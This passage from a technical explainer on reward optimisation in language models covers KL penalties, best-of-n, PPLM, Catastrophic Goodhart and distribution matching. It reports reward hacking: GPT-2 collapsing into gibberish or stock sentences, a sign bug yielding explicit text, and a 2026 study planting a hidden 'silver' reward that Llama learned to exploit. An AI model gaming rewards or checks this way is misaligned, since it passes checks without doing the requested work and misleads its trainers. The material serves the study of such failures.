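This is Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and Z as the overall share of its replies that the classifier would label joyful. The best policy is the reference model conditioned on the label "joy".

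In the example, Z is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.11, and the new shares are 0.41, 0.50 and 0.09. A developer could get the same distribution without training by sampling replies from the reference model and keeping each one with a probability equal to its joy score. This would take about nine draws, on average, for every reply kept.

If the classifier is wrong, the policy conditions on a wrong judgement. Suppose readers would call "Yay yay yay!" joyful only 10% of the time. Conditioning on their judgement would give the string a share of 1%, whereas conditioning on the classifier's gives it 9%. A better optimiser would only bring the share closer to 9%. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly, and better training can fix only the bad approximation.

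Conditioning is nevertheless mild steering. A probability can't exceed 1, so no text can become more than 1/Z times as likely, which is about nine times here. This limit depends on weighting the log-probability by exactly β. With a weight of 5β, the multiplier is p⁵, as if five independent raters all had to call the reply joyful, and the string's share rises to 0.53. With the raw probability as the reward, the multiplier is exp(p/β), which isn't the probability of any label, so the Bayesian reading fits less well.

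A word list can also serve as a condition. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a ban on curse words, which removes every text containing one and leaves the others in their original proportions. For a topic, the program would instead keep only replies that contain a listed word. The result would be the reference model conditioned on using a listed word, which would include off-topic replies, such as one about the coach to Leeds if "coach" is on the list.

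Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is little help in choosing training settings. It also doesn't explain why, in one large set of experiments, average reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the divergence.

### A bounded and an unbounded reward

A classifier probability lies between 0 and 1, so it can shift the odds between two texts by a factor of at most exp(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5, 148 at β = 0.2 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The limit also applies to whole classes of text. If the reference model writes a certain kind of gibberish once in a billion replies, training at β = 0.1 can make it appear at most about twice in 100,000. At β = 0.05, the limit rises to 485 million, and the gibberish could make up almost a third of all replies. A bounded reward therefore protects well only if β is not too small.

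A classifier's joy score cannot exceed 1, so it can multiply a reply's weight by at most exp(1/β), or about 148 at β = 0.2, however many times the reply repeats "yay". With an uncapped word count, each additional listed word raises the reward by 1 and multiplies the weight by that factor again, without limit.

The penalty opposes this by making improbable words expensive. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, split the objective into three parts:

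J(π) = average of [r(y) + β log ρ(y)] + β H(π)

Here H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The middle part is the price of a text. If the reference model gives a listed word a probability of 0.02, adding it lowers log ρ by 3.91. At β = 0.2, that costs 0.78, while the word earns 1. The text's weight changes by a factor of 148 × 0.02, or about 3, so the version with the extra word is three times as probable as the version without it. With ten such words the factor is about 53,000. (This assumes that the added word leaves the probabilities of the other words unchanged.)

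In general, stuffing increases the objective as long as the word's negative log-probability is less than 1/β. A word with a probability of 0.02 meets this condition when β is below 0.26. At β = 0.2, the word's probability must be above 0.0067.

The effect on a whole reply can be large. Suppose listed words have a combined probability of 0.02 at every position in a reply of fixed length. The best policy uses a listed word about 13% of the time at β = 0.5 and about 75% of the time at β = 0.2. If the length isn't fixed, there is no best policy at β = 0.2, because Z grows without limit as longer replies are included. A maximum length prevents that, but most of the probability then goes to replies of that length.

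Repetition can lower a word's surprisal further. If three uses of "baseball" in a row raise the probability of a fourth to 0.5, the fourth has a surprisal of only 0.69 nats, and its factor at β = 0.2 is 74 instead of 3.

The presence of a topic word and the topic-word count divided by length both lie between 0 and 1, so these rewards have the same limit as a classifier probability. If the count is capped at k words, the limit is exp(k/β). A classifier's raw score, which Zhao and colleagues used for non-toxicity, has no upper bound. A log-probability can't rise above 0 but can fall indefinitely, so it can make unwanted text extremely rare.

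### Picking the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling uses a score to select a model's output without changing any parameters. The program draws n replies from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. *MojiTalk* did this with five candidates per message.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each reply, assuming that no two replies have the same reward:

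P(y) = F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and G(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The formula works because the best of n draws scores no higher than y only if none of them scores higher. For the three weekend replies, F is 0.90, 0.99 and 1. Best-of-10 returns the dull reply with probability 0.35, the picnic with probability 0.56 and the string with probability 0.10. With n = 100, the string's probability rises to 0.63.

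Best-of-n sampling can make a reply at most n times as likely, because the reply must appear among the n draws. With n = 100, a string that the reference model writes once in a million replies will appear at most once in 10,000. Only the ranking matters, so a reply with forty listed words has the same advantage over one with three as a reply with four would. A runaway word count is therefore much less dangerous here than in training.

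Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula researchers often use as the exact value. It gives 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. In the weekend example, the true value for n = 10 is 0.90. The formula is accurate when n is not too large and each possible output is very unlikely, as with long texts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar upper limits for other measures of divergence. For the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped, the limit is n − 1 − log n, or about 6.7 nats for n = 10.

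Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n gave a better trade-off between success and divergence than training with a penalty. But the model has to write n replies for every message. Best-of-n also can't find replies that the reference model almost never writes. If none of the n replies contains a listed word, they all score 0 and the program returns an ordinary reply.

### Reweighting the next word

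A program can change the probabilities of the next word as the model writes, instead of choosing among finished replies. The simplest version multiplies the probability of every listed word by a fixed factor. Yang and Klein's WDEC baseline did this, and its output collapsed into repetition. Adding 4 to the raw score of each listed word multiplies its weight by 55, and adding 8 multiplies it by 2,981. A count reward would give the same factors per word at β = 0.25 and β = 0.125.

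This arithmetic helps explain why the collapse was so sudden. With a bonus of 4, the listed words take half the total probability if GPT-2 assigns them a combined 1.8% before the bonus. With a bonus of 8, they need only 0.03%, which GPT-2 might assign them in ordinary text on almost any topic.

FUDGE, Yang and Klein's own method, would sample exactly from the reference model conditioned on the label if its classifier's predictions were perfect. At each step, it would multiply a token's probability by the ratio of the label's probability after that token to the label's probability before it. Multiplying these ratios together cancels the intermediate values and leaves the label's probability given the whole text, divided by the label's overall probability. Yang and Klein could have strengthened the effect by multiplying the classifier's output by a constant, but chose not to because the result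 would no longer be conditioning. They also considered only GPT-2's 200 most likely next tokens, so a token outside that set can't enter the text, whatever its score.

Yang and Klein used FUDGE to steer a Spanish–English translation model towards formal language. The average formality score rose only from 0.45 to 0.51, but the BLEU score also rose slightly, from 17.0 to 18.0. Passing the translations through a separate model trained to rewrite text formally raised formality to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.9. Yang and Klein report that this approach lost the original meaning.

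### Gradient steps in PPLM

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, changed the model's internal state instead of its parameters or its output probabilities. While writing, GPT-2 stores a set of numbers for each earlier token, and its next prediction depends on this stored history. Their method, PPLM, adjusts the history before each new token:

1. It runs GPT-2 and calculates how strongly the text shows the wanted property.
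2. It calculates the gradient of that score, which gives the direction in which to change the stored history.
3. It takes 3 to 10 small steps in that direction, while also reducing the KL divergence from GPT-2's unmodified prediction.
4. It runs GPT-2 again with the changed history, mixes the new probabilities with the original ones and samples a token.

For a topic, the score is

log [p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ)]

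where the terms are the probabilities that each listed word comes next. The maximum is 0, which the method would reach only if the next word were certain to be on the list. Pushed all the way at every step, this score would therefore produce nothing but listed words. Smaller steps have a more useful effect, because the stored history also influences other words. In a sample steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws".

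For sentiment, the score is the log-probability from a small classifier trained on film reviews. The classifier reads GPT-2's internal representation of the text so far and of one further step. The next token has not been chosen yet, so PPLM feeds in a probability-weighted average of the possible tokens. This keeps the calculation smooth enough to have a gradient.

Dathathri and colleagues warn that following the classifier alone would quickly lead to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", so they include the KL term in step 3 and the mixing in step 4.

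The experiments covered seven topics and two sentiments. Human judges compared texts in pairs, marked which had the wanted topic or sentiment, and rated fluency from 1 to 5. The figures for weighted decoding, which directly adjusts the probabilities of the next word, come from a separate set of comparisons.

| Method | On topic (%) | Fluency, topics | Wanted sentiment (%) | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
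| GPT-2, no steering | 11.1 | 3.60 | 19.3 | 3.54 |
| Best of several samples | 15.8 | 3.68 | 41.5 | 3.65 |
| Gradient steps | 46.9 | 3.39 | 39.6 | 2.79 |
| Gradient steps, best of several samples | 51.7 | 3.52 | 73.7 | 3.29 |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7 | 3.48 | 18.9 | 3.67 |

Picking the best sample more than doubled the success rate for sentiment but barely helped with topics. Dathathri and colleagues explain that GPT-2 often writes negative text without steering, so a few samples are likely to include a suitable one. It rarely writes about a given topic by chance, and the gradient steps made a much larger difference for topics.

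Weighted decoding failed completely on sentiment. It scored each possible next word by the sentiment of the text up to and including that word, and a single word probably changes that score very little. FUDGE avoids this problem by predicting whether the finished text will have the desired attribute.

The gradient steps made the sentiment texts noticeably less fluent, with a rating of 2.79, although their average perplexity was almost the same as without steering (41.8 against 42.1). Choosing the best of several samples restored some fluency, partly because the program first discarded repetitive texts. The improvement in sentiment was smaller when measured with a second classifier trained on different reviews, but the combined method still raised success from 52.2% to 78.8%.

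Dathathri and colleagues also tested a GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues had trained for positive sentiment. The second classifier found the wanted sentiment in 77.8% of its texts, nearly the same as for PPLM. But human judges found it in far fewer (13.3% or 26.7%, depending on the table in the paper), and the average perplexity was 217, which suggests that training had taken the model much further from ordinary text than PPLM did. This compares the two routes only loosely, because Ziegler and colleagues trained their model on human judgments, not on PPLM's classifier.

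### How extreme the text can become

The methods differ in how much more likely they can make a single text.

| Method | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|
| Best of n samples | n times |
| Conditioning on a label | 1 / (the label's share of the reference model's texts) |
| Training with a penalty, reward between 0 and 1 | exp(1/β) |
| Training with a penalty, uncapped count | exp(C/β) for a text with C listed words |
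| Fixed factor f for each listed word | f to the power C |
| Gradient steps | no simple formula; depends on the size and number of steps |
| Training without a penalty | no limit until the text is certain |

If the reference model writes a string once in a million replies, best-of-100 can raise that string's share to at most 0.01% of replies. Training on a classifier probability at β = 0.1 can raise it to about 2%, and training without a penalty can raise it to 100%. Training on an uncapped count can bring it close to 100% even with a penalty, if the string contains enough listed words. The trained prompts of the 2022 chatbot study don't fit into the table, because each prompt gives the frozen chatbot a different distribution to write from.

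Methods often stay well below these limits. Training does, for example, if the policy never samples the string. But training can reach the string gradually, through strings that are slightly more common and score slightly less, whereas best-of-n always samples from the reference model.

### When a KL penalty fails to protect

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards that can be extremely wrong on rare texts. It writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, and power-law errors are heavy-tailed.

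They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs such a policy by making the highest-scoring texts slightly more common. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³:

- A reward above 1,000 occurs once in a billion texts. Raising that to one in 100 adds at least about 10 to the average reward and costs about 0.15 nats.
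- A reward above 1,000,000 occurs once in 10¹⁸ texts. Raising that to one in 100,000 also adds about 10, but costs only 0.0003 nats.

The rarer the texts, the smaller the penalty for the same gain in reward, so the gain outweighs the penalty at any value of β. In the second case, 99.999% of the replies still come from the reference model. The policy's average reward is far higher, but its true quality is almost unchanged, assuming that V is light-tailed.

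Adjusting β to hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, may not help with such a reward. Kwa and colleagues expect the policy to use the permitted divergence to exploit ever more extreme errors in the reward instead of improving quality. They consider this likely but don't claim to have proved it, and they note that training could also produce a different policy.

With light-tailed errors, a small divergence guarantees a small change in average reward. If the error is also independent of the true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. This result depends on independence. In one counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of quality but is large only for mediocre texts. Selecting for a very high proxy reward then selects mediocre texts with large positive errors, and quality ends up no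 better than at the start.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 looked roughly normally distributed, and those for random tokens showed no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for token strings with very high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, while its KL divergence from the original model would rise by more than 13 nats. They could not search every possible string, so a more extreme one may exist.

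A classifier probability can't fail in this way, because its average can rise by at most 1. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards for this reason. Such rewards can still be gamed in ordinary ways, as the weekend example shows. In earlier experiments, quality declined under strong optimisation even with reward models like the ones Kwa and colleagues tested. They suspect that the error was not independent of quality, and that texts with large errors tend to be bad in other ways.

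When the reward is a word count, the outcome depends on how the reference model repeats itself. If each further listed word always has a probability of 0.02, the probability of a high count falls exponentially, and a β above 0.26 limits stuffing. If each repetition makes the next one more likely, that probability falls more slowly, and a loop that hardly ever ends could make the count effectively heavy-tailed. A maximum reply length limits the damage but may still allow hundreds of listed words. Capping the count at two or three removes the problem because no reply can score higher.

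## Gibberish, repetition and narrowing under strong optimisation

The optimum formula describes the end point of training, but not the text policies produce along the way. Under strong optimisation, policies have written gibberish, steered every story to the same theme and repeated one fluent sentence thousands of times. The best-documented cases date from 2019 and 2020 and involve GPT-2, now an old model. Runs from 2026 on a small Llama model add measurements of how quickly a rewarded word spreads.

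### Sentiment training without a KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues tested their method in a controlled setting by replacing human raters with the sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The reward was the classifier's raw score, which has no upper limit. They gave GPT-2 a book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, and it generated a 24-token continuation.

Without the KL penalty, the continuations turned into gibberish. The paper prints two continuations for each of three unrelated excerpts, and all six are identical: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave the policy's output an average raw score of about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. Words such as "easily" and "instantly" are probably common in praise for gadgets, but reviewers don't string them together like this.

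The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many different texts. With the bonus, the six printed samples differ from one another but are still gibberish, and all contain the phrase "Love this ride instantly". The average score was again about +8.0. The bonus does not prevent gibberish because, unlike the KL penalty, it does not penalise improbable text, and a random string adds as much variety as a sentence does.

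With the penalty in place, training on a sentiment classifier produced readable prose. In one continuation a constable looks up "with a friendly smile", and in another a speaker calls a local politician "a real hero" twice in two sentences. Some continuations aren't cheerful at all, such as one that only introduces three detective sergeants. Others sound more like a customer than a character in a novel, such as "I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it."

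Between these extremes, policies that moved further from the reference model earned more reward and wrote less natural text. For a smaller GPT-2, the researchers estimated the best possible reward at each divergence by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them with the formula for the optimum. After 2 million training continuations, the policies still fell well short of that reward, but longer training closed most of the gap. Longer training can therefore increase the optimisation pressure on a classifier even at the same divergence.

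A fixed β did not guarantee a fixed divergence either. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments, the researchers therefore adjusted β at every step:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the divergence is 15 nats and the target is 10, e is limited to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes 35 steps to double, so the divergence can stay above the target for some time. When the divergence is below the target, the rule lowers β, which weakens the penalty.

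### A reversed sign

During the same project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what the human labellers liked least. Ziegler and colleagues explain that a reversed reward would usually have led to incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy stayed close to natural language, presumably because the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

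The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that any labeller should be able to stop a run, as workers at Toyota can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

The penalty kept the text fluent regardless of which direction the reward pushed, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the problem. Anyone who read a few samples would have noticed it.

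### Wedding parties for every opening

Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2019 study, has described another accident from his time at OpenAI. The account is second-hand, and the writer who retold it did so loosely and without figures. By this account, researchers accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever opening it was given from a collection of fiction, the model ended up describing a wedding party. The story usually got there by reasonable steps, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

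One explanation, proposed in an online discussion of the case, is that the sentiment model was weak and probably far more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A recovery from illness can be just as happy, but text about it also mentions the illness. If weddings score even slightly higher than everything else, strong optimisation leads to a wedding from any starting point. The account includes no scores that could confirm this.

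Even an accurate reward can lead to this kind of collapse, so the reward model may have scored weddings correctly. Each story could seem successful when read alone, and only someone who compared many would have noticed the problem.

### One sentence, 4,418 times

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, measured this kind of narrowing in 17 experiments with the smallest GPT-2. Nine experiments required the text to contain a particular word. These words ranged in frequency from "US", which appeared in about 7 of 1,000 GPT-2 texts, to "amusing", which appeared in about 6 of 100,000. Four experiments required at least one word from a list about kitchens, fantasy, politics or computers. The other four required a classifier to label the text positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait. The reward was 1 if a text met the requirement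 and 0 otherwise.

The researchers compared their own method, which trains the policy to match a target distribution, with plain REINFORCE and a KL-penalised version of PPO modelled on Ziegler and colleagues' work.

| | REINFORCE | PPO with KL penalty | Distribution matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that meet the requirement | maximum reached very early | slightly more than with matching | steady rise, still below 100% at the end |
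| Drift from GPT-2 | very large | larger than with matching | smallest |
| Diversity | very low | lower than with matching, and very low in 5 of 17 experiments | highest overall |
| Stability | not a stated problem | poor | good |
| Samples for "very positive" | different strings made of the same few words | one sentence 4,418 times in 10,000, another 3,560 times | printed samples occur once each |

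For the "very positive" label, REINFORCE produced strings such as "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". The penalised method produced fluent but repetitive text. "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" made up 44% of its output, and a sentence beginning "Be the first to know" made up another 36%. Both look like appeals from news websites, and GPT-2's training data probably contained many copies of them.

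Khalifa and colleagues also gave REINFORCE a different reward, equal to the probability GPT-2 assigned to the text if it met the requirement and 0 otherwise. This reward is highest for the single most probable text that meets the requirement, and all 10,000 samples were the sentence about journalism. Adding the likelihood of a reply to the reward, as the 2021 chatbot study did, can discourage gibberish, but it can also push the model further towards stock phrases.

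A check for repeated words within each text would catch REINFORCE's strings but not the sentence about journalism, which repeats no words. A perplexity check would miss that sentence too. Self-BLEU does catch it, because it compares outputs with one another.

### Why the KL penalty allowed the collapse

When the reward is either 1 or 0, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every text that meets the requirement by the same factor, so these texts keep their original proportions. The repeated sentences therefore appear because training failed to reach the optimum, not because the reward scores them higher.

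One possible cause is the target divergence, which Khalifa and colleagues set to 6 nats for the penalised method in all 17 experiments. A policy that always uses "US" but otherwise keeps GPT-2's proportions has a divergence of log(1/0.007), or about 5 nats. No optimum for this requirement reaches 6 nats, so an adjustment rule like Ziegler and colleagues' would keep lowering β. The policy could then reach the target only by departing from those proportions, for instance by repeating a few sentences. Repeating common sentences would incur the smallest penalty, because the penalty for each sentence is the logarithm of how much more often the policy writes it than GPT-2 does.

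For "amusing", the same target is too strict. Using the word in every text would take 9.7 nats, and at 6 nats it can appear in at most about two thirds of texts. Setting a different target for each requirement would have made the comparison with distribution matching fairer. But a developer using the penalised method would face the same difficulty, because the right target depends on how rare the wanted text is.

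### Matching a target distribution

Khalifa and colleagues begin by defining the distribution they want. For a requirement that every text should meet, it is the reference model conditioned on that requirement:

p(y) = ρ(y) × b(y) / Z

where ρ is the reference model, b(y) is 1 if text y meets the requirement and 0 otherwise, and Z is the share of the reference model's texts that meet it. Of all distributions in which every text meets the requirement, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model.

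The optimum of the penalised objective differs from the target distribution because it leaves some probability on texts that fail. Suppose a word occurs in one text in 1,000. It would appear in every text from the target distribution, but in 13% of texts from the best penalised policy at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1.

Training then moves the policy towards p by making −Σ p(y) log π(y) as small as possible. This quantity becomes very large if the policy almost stops writing a text that the target contains, so it discourages the narrowing that the usual KL penalty can miss. The researchers can't sample from p directly. They draw texts from another distribution q instead, and correct for the difference with a weight:

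change in parameters ∝ [ρ(y) b(y) / q(y)] × gradient of log π(y)

Suppose two texts meet the requirement, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, so their target shares are two thirds and one third. If q and the policy both give the first text 0.8 and the second 0.2, the weights are 0.02/0.8 = 0.025 and 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. The first text, which has become too common, gets half the weight of the second. Averaged over many samples, the updates move the policy back towards the target shares.

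Under REINFORCE, both texts earn a reward of 1. Once the policy writes only these two texts, the average update is zero, whatever their shares. If chance shifts the policy towards one of them, nothing corrects the shift, and a text that disappears from the samples cannot recover.

At first q is GPT-2 itself, which writes "amusing" in about one text in 17,000, so nearly all samples are useless. Whenever the policy gets closer to the target than q is, the method replaces q with the policy, so later samples contain the word more often. In tests with "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", this made training much faster than keeping q fixed, especially for rarer words.

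### The cost of keeping variety

Every output in distribution matching's target distribution meets the requirement, but not every output from the trained model did. The average share that met it was still rising when training stopped. In a separate comparison on 500 continuations, the policy trained for positive sentiment met its requirement 56% of the time, and the one trained for negative sentiment 51%. PPLM, the gradient method of Dathathri and colleagues, reached 52% for positive and 14% for negative, with about twice the perplexity. The same kind of classifier was used for both steering and grading.

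The shortfall also occurs with ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues sampled a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". They set aside 500 and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest. The version that best predicted the 500 unseen texts used the word in only 56% of its own output. Further training raised that share, but by then the model had begun to memorise its training examples.

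The researchers point out that if variety doesn't matter, a model can reach 100% success by always writing the same acceptable sentence. When a program can check the requirement, a developer can also discard the failures, which would preserve the variety of the remaining texts. At a success rate of 56%, this takes fewer than two attempts per usable text on average.

A target distribution can also specify a share between 0 and 100%, which a reward for individual texts does not do directly. GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time. Training with a target of 50% raised this to about 36%. Another run had targets of 40% each for science and art, and 10% each for business and sports. Science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 32%, while sports fell from 19.5% to 12% and business stayed near 10%. The same approach could be used to train a chatbot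 with a target of sounding joyful in a third of its replies instead of all of them.

For a single yes-or-no property, a penalised reward can have the same optimum as distribution matching if β is set correctly. Raising the property's share from 7.4% to 50% requires multiplying its odds by 12.5, which corresponds to β = 0.40. Distribution matching derives this factor from the requested share, whereas a developer using a penalty would have to calculate β or find it by trial and error.

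However, it doesn't fix the proxy. The program identified women's biographies by counting pronouns, and it identified professions using word lists that put "student" under science and "queen" under business and politics.

### A hidden keyword on a small Llama model

The GPT-2 experiments show what a policy ends up writing but give less evidence of how quickly it picks up an unwanted habit. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measures this speed using a deliberately planted fault. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts model training, also uses the report to advertise free credits for outsiders to run similar experiments.

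The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, for 100 steps of 128 outputs each. In most runs the model had to write a short text that met listed requirements, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. A program checked these and gave a visible score. It also gave a hidden reward for a word that had nothing to do with the task, usually "silver":

reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden reward

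The hidden reward, which the prompt never mentioned, is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't, and w sets its weight. Since the word is either present or absent, nobody has to judge whether gaming has occurred.

### Starting frequency and speed

In one set of runs, the company dropped the requirements and asked for a story about an ancient forest, rewarding a different word in each run.

| Word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contain it |
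|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Among words that started above about 1%, each doubling of the starting frequency reduced the number of steps needed by three to five, according to Prime Intellect. Rarer words took much longer. At 0.16%, only about one in five batches of 128 stories contains "Tuesday", and the optimiser has nothing to reinforce in the others. Once the word appears in every batch, each update can make it more common, which gives the next update more examples to reinforce.

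The figures for the rarest words are unreliable. All six starting frequencies match whole numbers of stories out of 640, which suggests that the company measured them on a sample of that size. If so, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.004% and 0.9%, so the order of these three words before training is uncertain.

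Prime Intellect concludes that there is no safe level of rarity, and that rare ways of gaming a reward are slow to develop but still possible. The runs support this for words that the model occasionally writes. They don't test a word that it writes once in a million stories, which would have had only about a 1% chance of appearing in a run's 12,800 outputs. A longer run would give such a word more chances to appear, and "Tuesday" took over even though it was almost absent from a check before training.

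Rewarding "Tuesday" also changed which other words appeared in the stories. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The company suggests that the model moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a named weekday fits better. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, since a forest story can easily include a copper key. A reward for one word can therefore change much more of a text than that word, and changes in unrelated vocabulary may help people detect an unintended reward.

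### Easy, hard and moderate tasks

Another set of runs used the same prompts and rewarded "silver" throughout, but changed how the program combined the visible checks.

| Visible score | Its course in training | Steps until half the outputs contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
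| Average of all checks | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Gaming was fastest when the task was too hard to make progress on, and fairly fast when there was nothing left to improve. In both cases, every output got nearly the same visible score, so the hidden word accounted for most of the difference in reward.

A small reward for one word can have a large effect if the trainer divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group, as GRPO does. For example, suppose one of eight replies contains "silver", and the word adds 0.1 to the reward. If the visible part of the reward is the same for all eight, the word gives its reply an advantage of 2.65. If the visible part varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, the word contributes about 0.43. Without the division, the word's average contribution would be the same in both cases.

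Prime Intellect also tried forbidding the letter "v", so that no response containing "silver" could meet every requirement. This sped up the gaming, because so many words contain a "v" that the visible score soon stopped improving and the hidden reward was the only way to gain more. A check that conflicts with a known fault can make the fault worse if most outputs fail the check anyway.

A difference of a few steps is weak evidence that two settings differ, because the report gives a single figure for each setting and no spread over repeated runs. A run without a system prompt, apparently scored by the same average of all checks, passed the halfway point at step 64 instead of 58. The difference between 38 and 77 is more convincing than the ranking of the three settings in between.

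### An instruction that sped gaming up

In a further test, the company added a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before each task. One version told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, and another allowed it to optimise for any scoring patterns.

| System prompt | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | step 64 | step 66 |
| Ban on metals | step 41 | step 53 |
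| Permission to optimise for scoring patterns | step 51 | not within 100 steps |

The ban sped up the use of "silver" in both models. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes related words more likely, and that small models handle the "do not" less reliably than the topic. If so, this may be the starting-frequency effect again. Counting how often each model writes "silver" under the ban before training would test this.

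This prompt banned a subject that happened to include the hidden word. It didn't mention rewards or gaming, although the company's summary says that an instruction not to game the reward had the opposite effect. The result is a reason to be careful about naming unwanted content in a prompt during training, at least with small models, but it doesn't show that a plain warning against gaming would backfire. The permission prompt sped up gaming in the smaller model and apparently delayed it in the larger one.

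### Training dynamics or a faulty reward

Prime Intellect attributes reward gaming to training dynamics. It argues that whether an unwanted behaviour takes hold depends on how often the behaviour appears at first and how much the model can still improve at the intended task. The usual view is that gaming comes from a misspecified reward, one that favours the wrong behaviour. Prime Intellect first calls its view complementary to this one, but later in the same report claims to have reframed the problem from specification to dynamics.

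The evidence fits the first, more modest claim. In every run that led to gaming, the reward gave credit for a word the task did not require. If w had been zero, "silver" would have had no advantage, no matter how flat the visible score was. All five difficulty settings also passed the halfway point within 100 steps, so the dynamics changed how soon gaming took hold but did not prevent it.

The company mainly argues that the same reward function can lead to very different amounts of gaming. The difficulty runs don't quite show this, because requiring all checks instead of one changes the visible part of the reward. They could equally be evidence that a well-specified task takes longer to game. The system prompts are a cleaner test because they left the scoring unchanged. There, the ban made a difference of 13 to 23 steps.

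The GPT-2 experiments support both views. Without a penalty, Ziegler and colleagues' policy wrote a string that did have a very high reward. A better optimiser would only have found such strings sooner, so the fault was in the specification. But in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, all texts labelled very positive earned the same reward, and the best policy under the penalty would have kept their variety, so the collapse onto two sentences came from training.

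Training dynamics also matter in practice because developers rarely know which word or phrase a reward scores too highly. Prime Intellect recommends examining other rewards when the visible score suddenly drops. It also reports that the hidden reward's variance across outputs peaked within two steps of the point where half of them contained the word. This is expected, since the variance of a yes-or-no reward is always highest when half the outputs receive it.

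So far these findings come only from the company's own report, which tested a model with one billion parameters and repeated part of the work on one with three billion. Longer runs would show whether moderate difficulty can limit gaming or only delay it. If "silver" eventually appeared in nearly every output under all five settings, the difference between 38 and 77 steps would matter little in a run of several thousand.

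## Word and format checks as rewards in instruction training

Users often add requirements to a request, such as a maximum length or a word the answer must include. A program can check many of these, and since 2024 developers have used such checks as rewards when training general-purpose models. Unlike a topic-word count, these checks measure something the user explicitly requested. They still cover only part of what the user wants, and models have learned to pass them with replies that barely answer the request.

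### From a requirement to a reward

A training prompt combines a request x with a list of constraints c₁ to cₙ. The request might be to summarise an article, and the constraints might be to write exactly three sentences, use the word "climate" at least twice and avoid commas. Each constraint has its own verifier, usually a short Python function that returns 1 if the reply y meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, the reward is the share of constraints that the reply meets:

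reward = (1/n) × [v₁(y) + v₂(y) + … + vₙ(y)]

A summary that has three sentences and no commas but uses "climate" only once earns 0.67. Three comma-free sentences about office politics that use "climate" twice earn 1, because none of the three functions compares the text with the article. A keyword verifier checks whether words from a very short list appear, or how often, so it has the same weaknesses as a topic-word count.

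### IFEval and Tülu 3

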